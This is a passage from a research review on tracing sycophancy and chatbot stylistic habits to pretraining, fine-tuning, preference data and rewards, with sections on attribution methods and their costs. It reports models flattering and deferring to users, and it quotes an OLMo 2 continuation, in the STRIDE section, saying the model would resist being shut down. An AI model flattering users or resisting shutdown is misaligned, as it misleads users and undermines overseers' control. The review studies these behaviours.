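| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
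| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's biggest rise in agreement with opinions came later, in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

The combined scores don't show how OLMo 3's manner changed. One part of ELEPHANT uses posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, DPO made the model more comforting but also more likely to question the user's account. It raised the share of replies that emotionally validated the user from 74.0% to 87.6%, and lowered the share that accepted the user's framing of the dispute from 87.7% to 70.5%. Only 6.7% of human responses were validating. A search for the source of "sycophancy"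 could therefore give different answers for a flattering tone and for agreement.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found that even base models defer to a claim in the prompt. Dropping an answer because the user objects to it was largely absent from base models but present in every model with later training.

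This seems to conflict with the base models' high SycEval scores. Part of the explanation may be that Yang and colleagues' run of SycEval mixed the two behaviours by stating half of the wrong claims before the question and half after the model's answer. This mixing cannot explain rates well above 50%. But when the objection came after the answer, the base models had to continue a transcript ending in "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer should change.

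Yang and colleagues also scored the training data along a trait direction for sycophancy. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, so the researchers infer that SFT exposed them to more sycophancy overall. This comparison doesn't account for the difference between preferred and rejected responses, and the preferred ones scored higher in all three model families.

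The direction may also not capture sycophancy well. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring SFT datasets consisted of maths word problems, including one about a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle, so the direction may partly reflect named people and cheerful everyday scenes. Adding it to OLMo 3's activations at full strength raised the judged sycophancy of its replies by only 0.8 points out of 100. Yang and colleagues did not retrain any model without the high-scoring data.

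Their stage comparison is stronger evidence, but it can't identify the original source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had already been through preference training. OLMo 3 could have learned flattery during SFT from a model that acquired it from human raters. The comparison is also weak evidence about human preferences. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o judged responses from a pool of 22 models, as the RLHF Book's *From research to practice* shows, so the preferences were largely another model's.

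### Human raters, automated judges and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were in three collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The researchers count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. For sycophantic agreement alone, the gaps were 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points.

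Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreeable responses as weak, though many of the comparisons were ties. When the two responses in HH-RLHF differed, annotators preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. The preference also depended heavily on who was choosing and what they had been asked to do. For false or unfounded moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so it is unclear how much flattery such a preference would produce.

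The researchers trained models to test automated judging. Another language model wrote scoring instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness still penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". For each value, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a judge whose instructions favoured the value and one with a judge whose instructions favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the values emphasised and 36.93% with them suppressed. This gap had grown throughout training, and the rate was higher with the value emphasised in all 20 cases.

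Because only the scoring instructions differed, this is good evidence that a judge can cause flattery. It doesn't show how often that happens in practice, since the researchers deliberately picked values likely to favour it. With 20 random values, flattery increased in some cases and decreased in others.

The largest reported effect on behaviour came from personalisation, which involves no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message and tested 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2.95 points for automated judging, which came from a single small model, or with the gaps in human preferences, which describe labels rather than a model's behaviour. The researchers did not test SFT, so their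 results do not contradict those of Yang and colleagues.

A profile can bring out a model's tendency to flatter, but it doesn't explain why the tendency is stronger in some models. With the same profiles, inappropriate agreement rose by 0.3 points in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini. That difference must come from how the companies built and trained the two models, and neither company has published the data needed to trace it.

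## What attribution costs and how far its rankings can be trusted

Even if every company published its training data, anyone tracing a chatbot's flattery would still have to search that data and then check whether the search had worked. Both steps are expensive, and the second is often harder.

### Where the cost comes from

An influence function needs a separate gradient for each training example, whereas ordinary training keeps only the sum of the gradients over a batch. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the text through the model, because the calculation also has to go backwards through the layers. The inverse Hessian also takes a lot of computation for each model, even with the EK-FAC approximation.

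Keeping the gradients for later queries takes a lot of storage. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient for one document takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients for a billion documents would take up 14 exabytes. If each gradient were compressed to 8,192 numbers, as in LESS, they would take up about 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples from their dataset of extreme opinions. The last column shows those times scaled up to a billion documents on the same hardware.

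| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Years per billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 37.1 |
| Influence function | 1,161 | 36.8 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 4.5 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 1.8 |

The last column is only a rough guide. The first two rows exclude the inverse Hessian. Many pretraining documents are much longer than these examples, and larger models take more time per word, so the real figures could be far higher. But the work divides easily among processors, and a thousand copies of the same machine would finish the influence function calculation in about 13 days. One scan can also serve many queries, as it did for Grosse and colleagues. The 20-fold gap between influence functions and the vector filter is much larger than the factor of three expected from the arithmetic. The rest of the gap presumably comes from handling an enormous vector for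 every example, which better software might reduce.

Ranking OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs took Xiao and Aranguri 128 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, with LESS, but only 12 hours with activation vectors. At $2.50 an hour, that is $320 against $30. Using a language model to rate the responses for harm cost $500. These prices cover only the ranking. To find the 150 prompts that defined the behaviour, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 replies to each from two versions of the model, both with and without an added formatting instruction, for a total of about 3.2 million replies. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so the comparison is fair, but anyone who has to find the prompts first will pay much more than $30. Testing the four rankings then took 24 complete DPO runs.

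DABGO, which Berdoz and colleagues tried on Gutenberg books, has to run the whole corpus through a model twice for every generated passage it traces. If an influence score takes 20 times as long as a single pass, as in the table, DABGO is faster for up to about ten passages. Beyond that, a single scan with influence functions is faster, not counting the time spent on the Hessian.

### Cheaper methods and what they give up

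TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues built to trace facts in pretraining data, replaces each gradient with a much smaller set of random weighted sums. This loses some precision but roughly preserves the angles between gradients, so a researcher can store the sums and reuse them for every query. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise a few passages with unusually large gradients would rank high for almost any output. The scaling discards any information that the size of a gradient carried. TrackStar still has to compute one gradient per passage at the start.

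Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid this by testing documents in groups, much as laboratories pool blood samples. They assign each training document to several overlapping subsets. For each subset $k$, they train a small add-on, called a steering operator, that shifts the predictions of the original model:

$$\tilde{o}_k(x) = o_x + B(h_x)\,a_k.$$

Here $o_x$ contains the model's original scores for the possible next tokens of a text $x$, and $h_x$ is the activation at one layer. All subsets share the small network $B$, but each subset $k$ has its own matrix $a_k$. Each operator is trained to improve predictions on its own subset without changing predictions on other text, so it approximates a model that trained more heavily on that subset. To trace an output, a program applies each operator in turn and records how much the output's loss falls. It then searches for a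 short list of documents whose subset memberships explain the recorded changes in loss.

In a small example, six documents are each placed in a different pair of four subsets. If only the operators for subsets 1 and 3 make the output more probable, the likely source is the document in those two subsets. Four measurements are then enough to pick out one document from six. But if all four operators raise the probability equally, several combinations of sources would fit, including the document in subsets 1 and 2 with the one in 3 and 4, the document in 1 and 3 with the one in 2 and 4, and all six documents.

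STRIDE therefore works only if an output has few sources. The theory requires a number of subsets roughly proportional to $k\ln(n/k)$, where $k$ is the number of sources and $n$ the number of training examples. In their largest setting, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets for 11.4 million examples. With 50 sources, the formula gives about 617, well below the 1,000 used. With 10,000 sources, which is not many for a stylistic habit, it gives about 70,000. The method also assumes that documents' effects add up, which is false when either of two groups of documents is enough to teach a habit on its own.

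In one of their examples, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was given the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will" and continued that it would not be shut down, silenced or stopped. The document STRIDE ranked as most influential was a legal brief for federal contractors on what to do during a US government shutdown. The shutdown plea from Grosse and colleagues' largest model was traced to a scene with a talking computer, but this brief has little in common with the reply except a form of the phrase "shut down".

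Text matching takes the least compute because it doesn't use the model. OLMoTrace, for example, looks for exact runs of words that an output shares with trillions of tokens of training text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites it as an example of attribution by shared wording. OLMoTrace can show that a phrase occurs in the training data, which is often enough to answer a question about quotation. But it can't find the source of a habit with no fixed wording, such as understatement, or show that a matching document affected the model.

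For example, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing maths problems they had planted, then searched for the planted copies with AirRep, which compares texts using a separately trained network. AirRep found 89.8% of the copies for problems the model had memorised and 94.2% for problems it hadn't, so its success had little to do with what the model had learned.

### The linear datamodeling score

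A common yardstick for attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers choose random subsets $A_1, \dots, A_K$ of the training data, train a model on each and measure the behaviour $\phi$ in every model. The attribution method predicts the result for a subset by adding up its influence scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the measurements and the predictions:

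$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\phi(\theta^*_{A_k})\big\}_{k=1}^{K},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z \in A_k}\mathcal{I}(z,\phi)\big\}_{k=1}^{K}\Big).$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the predicted and true orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose a method ranks subsets 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the one predicted to produce the least flattering model to the one predicted to produce the most flattering. If the true order is 2, 1, 3, 4, the score is 0.8.

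Published scores for pretraining are much lower. Dagli and colleagues used 256 subsets and 500 test texts for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE scored highest at every size, between 0.16 and 0.18. On the largest model it scored 0.167 in 9.9 hours, so its predictions explain about 3% of the variation in the ranks. GTE, which compares texts by meaning without using the model under study, scored 0.128 in 3 hours. The gradient method LoGRA scored 0.114, with an estimated running time of 52 hours. STRIDE may also have an advantage because part of its training pushes the operators towards additive effects, and additive predictions score higher on the LDS.

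Chance differences between retrained models can lower an attribution method's score. If half of the variation between those models is due to chance, a perfect prediction of the data's effect would score only about 0.7.

For style, I think the random subsets are a bigger problem. In the earlier invented example, a habit has 10,000 sources, and $k$ sources give the model a $k/(k+100)$ chance of using a phrase. A random half of the data will contain about 5,000 of them, typically give or take 50, so the chance will usually stay within about 0.02 percentage points of 98.0%. Every retrained model would have the habit, and the tiny differences between them would be mostly noise, so the LDS couldn't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Leaving out whole kinds of text, such as all the greeting-card verse, would be a much better test.

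Usefulness for a practical task doesn't show which method's rankings to trust either. Dagli and colleagues used five methods to choose 1,000 of 100,000 examples for fine-tuning on each of 66 tasks. The average scores of the resulting models were all between 49.5 and 49.9, compared with 43.0 for a random choice, even though one of the methods, TF-IDF, only counts shared words.

### Agreement between methods

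Methods that give similar results on a task may be choosing similar data, so Schoenegger and Roth compared their rankings directly. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets: general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and a fact-tracing benchmark. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they scored 1,000 random training documents with 12 methods. Four methods compare gradients, three compare the model's internal states, two use separate embedding models and three use shared words.

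They calculated rank correlations over all 1,000 documents. They also drew random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared-word methods paired with embedding models. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding models was negligible. This grouping was broadly stable across models and datasets.

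Agreement could be weak even between methods of the same family. On the general instructions, the closest of the five datasets to what gives a chatbot its manner, one gradient method predicted the choices of another, which uses a Hessian, with only 56% accuracy. Accuracy was 11 to 20 percentage points higher on the other datasets, yet the rank correlation between Hessian-corrected and plain gradient methods was negligible overall. The discrepancy may be partly because the researchers fitted a new predictor for each test example. Such a predictor can reverse the order, so two methods that rank documents in opposite ways can still predict each other well.

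Some disagreement comes from the choice of behaviour to trace. Kowal and colleagues found correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 between ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence on three of their four datasets, although the two methods differ only in $\phi$.

None of this shows which family of methods is right, and Schoenegger and Roth deliberately did not measure accuracy. They warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. That is a serious worry if payments to authors depend on the result.

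The results of 60 comparisons read by hand are mildly encouraging for work on style. The word-matching method BM25 often picked up repeated prompt templates, while gradient and embedding methods tended to group examples with the same kind of reply. Some groups contained both refusals and statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, although their topics were unrelated.

### Reweighting and rewriting

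Disagreement would matter less if retraining reliably confirmed at least one kind of ranking. But Li and colleagues' 2024 study found, as Kowal and colleagues summarise it, that an example can have a large influence score and still make almost no difference to what the model does. A later study found the same problem with four newer models.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked supervised fine-tuning examples by influence with EK-FAC, selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and trained the model again. In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is a refusal. In a bottom-ranked example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response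 is a bluff.

If the influence scores are right, counting the top-ranked examples twice or deleting the bottom-ranked ones should make the model decline more often. In fact, the effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went the wrong way. The researchers then kept the prompts of the selected examples but replaced the responses with ones that decline to answer. After this change, the models declined the following percentages of unanswerable questions:

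| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every case, though only slightly for the bottom-ranked examples in Gemma. It also made the models decline some questions they should have answered.

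The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On the benchmark HarmBench, where a higher score means a safer model, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 84.1. Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly encourage refusal lowered the score to 81.6, while doubling the weight of those that supposedly discourage it raised the score to 86.3. Deleting the supposedly encouraging examples lowered the score to 82.5, but deleting random ones lowered it further, to 80.6. Rewriting the supposedly encouraging examples to teach the opposite cut the score to 41.6, while rewriting random ones cut it to 63.1.

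Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene, even if reweighting doesn't reveal it. That seems right, and it helps a developer who wants to change a model. It helps much less in explaining how the model came to behave as it does, because a rewritten response is new training data, and its effect doesn't show that the original response taught the model anything. Deletion tests more directly whether the original data caused the behavior, and here it mostly failed.

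The reason may be that the other 97.5% of the data could teach the same behaviour. Deletion can work for some narrow behaviours, as it did for harmful compliance in OLMo 2's preference data. Rewriting also requires a behaviour with a clear opposite. The opposite of flattery is candour, but it is hard to say what the opposite of a novelist's voice would be.

### Known sources for facts, but not for style

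For facts, researchers can build a test with known answers. *DataDignity* uses 3,537 articles that language models wrote about people, places and things that don't exist. The researchers trained nine existing models further on these articles and on altered versions of them, then asked short questions about the contents. They disguised many of the questions with filler, role-play or indirect wording. The decoys kept much of an article's wording but lacked the facts needed to answer the question, so a method that relied on resemblance would tend to choose them.

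The best of eleven text-matching methods placed a correct source among its top ten for 37.3% of the questions. Adding evidence from the model's activations raised this to 42.3%. A ranker trained to tell the known sources of answers from decoys reached 52.2%. Even under these favourable conditions, the best method failed to place a correct source in its top ten for almost half of the questions. The benchmark did not include influence functions, so its results don't show whether they would do better.

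A ranker of that kind needs examples with known sources, and nobody has them for a model's irony or tenderness. The closest substitute would be to plant a habit in the training data. A researcher could choose texts on many topics, add a remark about the weather to the end of each, and include unaltered texts on the same topics. After training, a good method should rank the altered texts above the others. But a planted habit is more uniform than anything in a real writer's prose, so a method that passes this test could still fail on natural habits.

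### Noise between training runs

Without known sources, retraining is the main check, and its results are noisy. If the three rates of harmful replies that Xiao and Aranguri measured after random removals differ only by chance, their standard deviation is about 0.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of one point, a researcher would then need roughly ten runs with the suspect data and ten without it. (Three results are too few for more than a rough estimate.)

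Luo and colleagues removed one source of noise by presenting the data in the same order in every run. This takes no extra compute, but the result applies only to that order.

### The minimum evidence for a stylistic attribution

A claim that certain texts gave a model its style should come with at least the following:

1. A measure of the habit that doesn't depend on the attribution method. This could be a count of dashes, or ratings by readers who don't know which model wrote which text.
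2. A comparison with cheap rankings. If BM25 finds equally influential texts, the gradients have added nothing.
3. A retraining test on whole groups of texts, repeated often enough to rule out noise. Removing the top-ranked texts should weaken the habit more than removing equally many other texts on the same topics.
4. A check on what else changed. If the replies also became shorter or less coherent, the texts may have taught something broader than the habit.
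5. A test in which the researchers add the texts to the training data of a model that lacks the habit. Removal alone will miss a source if another group of texts can take its place.

The removal test on the Gutenberg model comes closest among the literary examples, but it had no comparison with other texts on the same topics. A ranking that nobody has tested by retraining can still help in choosing which texts to test first.

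## Goblin metaphors and em dashes traced to rewards and training stages

A developer can sometimes trace a model's habit without scoring any training documents. Because it has records of its own training, it can count how often the habit appears across releases, settings and training stages, and look for where the count changes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search for its GPT-5 models, which had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

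### Creature metaphors in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the reply needs. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

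A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a pattern to it. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the assistant. One of these, "Nerdy", instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Compared with the rest of the traffic, the number of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

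$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the factor of 78 alone is not enough to attribute the metaphors to training, because a playful prompt encourages playful metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of reinforcement learning (RL) outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs with the creature words. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21), and 21 coin tosses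 produce 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time.

It is less clear whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the playfulness that came with them. Suppose one reply describes a software bug as a goblin that hides whenever the programmer looks, and another calls the bug intermittent. A reward for playfulness would give the first reply a higher score even if the word "goblin" itself made no difference. Either way, RL would make goblins more common. Changing "goblin" to "burglar" and scoring the reply again would show which explanation is right, without any retraining.

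The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training in both conditions. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions rose from 2% to 6% of replies with the instructions, they might have risen from 0.03% to 0.09% without them. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other settings. That is plausible, but anything else in the same training run that favoured creature metaphors could also have raised both rates.

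The habit may then have spread through the model's own outputs, which developers often reuse as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. A method that scored individual SFT examples would probably have ranked the goblin examples highly. It might have correctly identified where GPT-5.5 picked up the habit, but it would have missed the reward that originally made goblin mentions more common.

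OpenAI measured each of these patterns but inferred the causal chain connecting them. It does not report training two models that differed only in whether the Nerdy reward was used in training.

OpenAI's remedies can't replace that experiment. Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. But Nerdy had produced two-thirds of all mentions, so they would have dropped by about that much whatever had caused the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered out examples with creature words, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, that would not reveal which change was responsible. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to Codex for that model: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres,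 pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

The reward is still the best-supported source of the goblin metaphors, because OpenAI directly observed that it gave them higher scores, and RL is known to strengthen behavior that scores higher. We don't know where the first goblin metaphors came from. RL can only amplify metaphors that a model already produces occasionally, and OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

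### Em dashes and markdown

Outside researchers can't inspect OpenAI's rewards, so they work backwards from finished models. Their most popular subject is the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, traces models' use of it to markdown, a notation that uses symbols such as hyphens and asterisks to mark lists, headings and bold type in plain text. Pretraining data contains a lot of markdown, much of it from software sites, and dashes in markdown usually separate parts of the text.

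Freeburg proposes that models learn from this to organise text around such boundaries. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and lists disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation. Later training strengthens or weakens the tendency. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash is not a markdown symbol, so the proposal requires models to generalise from one kind of dash to another.

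To test this, Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first freely and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown. The table gives results for seven of them, per 1,000 words:

| Model | Em dashes, free | Em dashes, markdown forbidden | Markdown features, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
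| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so several of the models are well within the human range.

The instruction removed nearly all markdown from every model, and Freeburg takes the dashes that remained in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 as support for the theory. However, the instruction didn't cover dashes, so they could have remained whatever their origin. Freeburg anticipated this objection and banned em dashes in a second experiment, but GPT-4.1 still wrote 3.86 per 1,000 words. This shows that the habit is hard to suppress with an instruction, but it doesn't show what caused the habit.

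The models that lost their dashes are better evidence that dashes and markdown are linked. Forbidding markdown removed 98% of Claude Opus 4.6's dashes, as if they counted as formatting. Across all twelve models, the rates of dashes and markdown in the free essays have a rank correlation of about 0.59. But raters who like tidy, well-organised text could have encouraged both habits. The theory is also hard to refute, as Freeburg concedes, because a high dash rate can be explained by later training that amplified the tendency, and a low rate by later training that suppressed it. A stronger test would use a model pretrained on text with very little markdown, such as books or speech transcripts.

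Freeburg also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its finished version. The base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the finished model wrote none in 9,241. At the average rate of the human essays, 8,186 words would contain about 26, so the base model used fewer than people do. Freeburg sees the four as a latent tendency from pretraining, but pretraining did not produce overuse, at least in this family. The same comparison for GPT-4.1 or Claude would be more informative, but their base versions are not public.

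A rival theory is that the habit comes from old books. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, notes that GPT-3.5 did not have the habit, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes. Between the two releases, AI companies began scanning printed books for training data. Dashes in English peaked around 1860 at about 0.35% of words, compared with 0.25 to 0.275% in recent decades. That peak equals 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, close to GPT-4o's 4.12 in Freeburg's test but only a third of GPT-4.1's rate, so old books could explain at most part of the habit. Goedecke wonders why AI prose doesn't otherwise read more like *Moby-Dick*, and calls the theory largely speculative.

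Goedecke also checked whether raters in Africa, where OpenAI hired many of them, might have passed on a local habit of using em dashes often. In a sample of Nigerian English, em dashes made up only 0.022% of words, less than a tenth of the general rate.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, he said in an interview that the company had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. His account fits the fall in em dashes from 10.62 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4, since a developer can adjust later training between releases much more easily than it can replace the books in its pretraining data. It is unclear from his remarks whether OpenAI added the dashes through example responses, human ratings or a reward.

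### A direction that separates base models from finished ones

Studies of single habits don't show how much of the general chatbot style comes from training after pretraining. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. The texts came from five genres, including fiction, news and scientific abstracts, and the researchers kept only continuations about as long as the human originals.

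They first measured how much of each continuation consisted of word sequences that also occur in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, the human continuations overlapped most with that collection, followed by the base models' and then the finished models'. They then ran the texts through Pangram, a classifier that detects AI writing. It labelled 98.5% of the finished models' texts as AI-written, but only 9.2% of the base models'. Pangram was probably trained mostly on chatbot output, so it isn't a neutral measure of machine style. Still, the style it detects was largely absent before the later stages of training.

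Some of the gap arose because the finished models received their prompts in a chat format and the base models did not. When the researchers gave three pairs of models identical prompts, gaps of 31 to 90 percentage points remained.

To find out how the models represent this manner, Anand and colleagues subtracted the base model's average activation from the finished model's, much as one computes a persona vector. They then removed this direction from the finished model's activations while it wrote. In most of the 11 models, the prose became noticeably less typical of a chatbot, while removing random directions made almost no difference. In one story, for example, a Qwen model described a storm "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds". Without the direction, it wrote that "the rain came down so hard as we walked through it". Removing the direction sometimes damaged grammar and coherence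 too, so it doesn't contain only style.

The researchers also repeated the removal after each stage of training. For Tülu 3, the removal lowered the share of texts that Pangram recognised. The average drop was 43 percentage points after SFT, 3 after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 6 after the final RL stage. They conclude that SFT generally introduces the most stable part of the style. OLMo 3 doesn't fit this well, because the removal raised the share by 5 points after SFT and lowered it by 5 and 6 points after the two later stages.

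These numbers measure how much of the style removing one direction can eliminate, not how much each stage added. Pangram still recognised 99% of the final Tülu 3 model's texts, so the style was clearly present even though removing the direction hardly changed it. Counting how many unaltered texts Pangram recognises after each stage would better show when the style appeared. Anand and colleagues attribute the shift only to the later stages as a whole, and say that separating the effects of the ingredients would require controlled training runs from the same base model.

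### "Delve" and other overused words

Research into the sources of chatbot style began with single words. In 2023 and 2024, "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became common in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had risen sharply since 2020, excluding those with an obvious reason for the rise, such as "omicron". Of these, they kept the 21 words that GPT-3.5 also used more often than people did when writing abstracts.

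The pretraining data did not seem to be the cause. The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other scientific abstracts than in GPT-3.5's output, though OpenAI had not disclosed what it had trained the model on. Juzek and Ward also found no support for the popular theory that African raters had rewarded "delve" because it is common in their English. They searched a collection of regional varieties of English, but most of its samples had only about a million words each.

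They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because the word was already notorious as a sign of ChatGPT.

In their larger 2025 study, Juzek and Ward found that people slightly preferred the abstract with more overused words, choosing it 52.4% of the time. But when that abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise in Llama, people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out. Raters who worked before such words became notorious could have reacted differently.

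Could a preference as small as 52.4% produce a strong habit? The theory behind DPO gives a rough answer. If people prefer one text to another with probability $p$, and training fully fits that preference, the model's odds of writing the first text instead of the second are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the constant in the DPO loss that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a preference of 52.4% multiplies the odds by about 2.6, and a preference of 60% multiplies them by about 58. So a slight preference can become a marked habit, but 52.4% falls well short of the eighty-fold rise in "nuanced". A smaller $\beta$ or several rounds of training could make up the difference, since the factors from successive rounds multiply. Real training rarely fits preferences this exactly, so the formula only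 shows what is possible.

Later work extends the finding beyond English. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Juzek compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news text in 34 languages and found that a verb meaning roughly "emphasise" was overused in 24 of them. If the preference data is mostly English, a model could learn to favour "emphasise" in English and then overuse its translations in other languages. The Korean study gives another possible explanation, that the model may simply use formal words in careful writing.

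### Pretraining text, raters, rewards and recycled outputs

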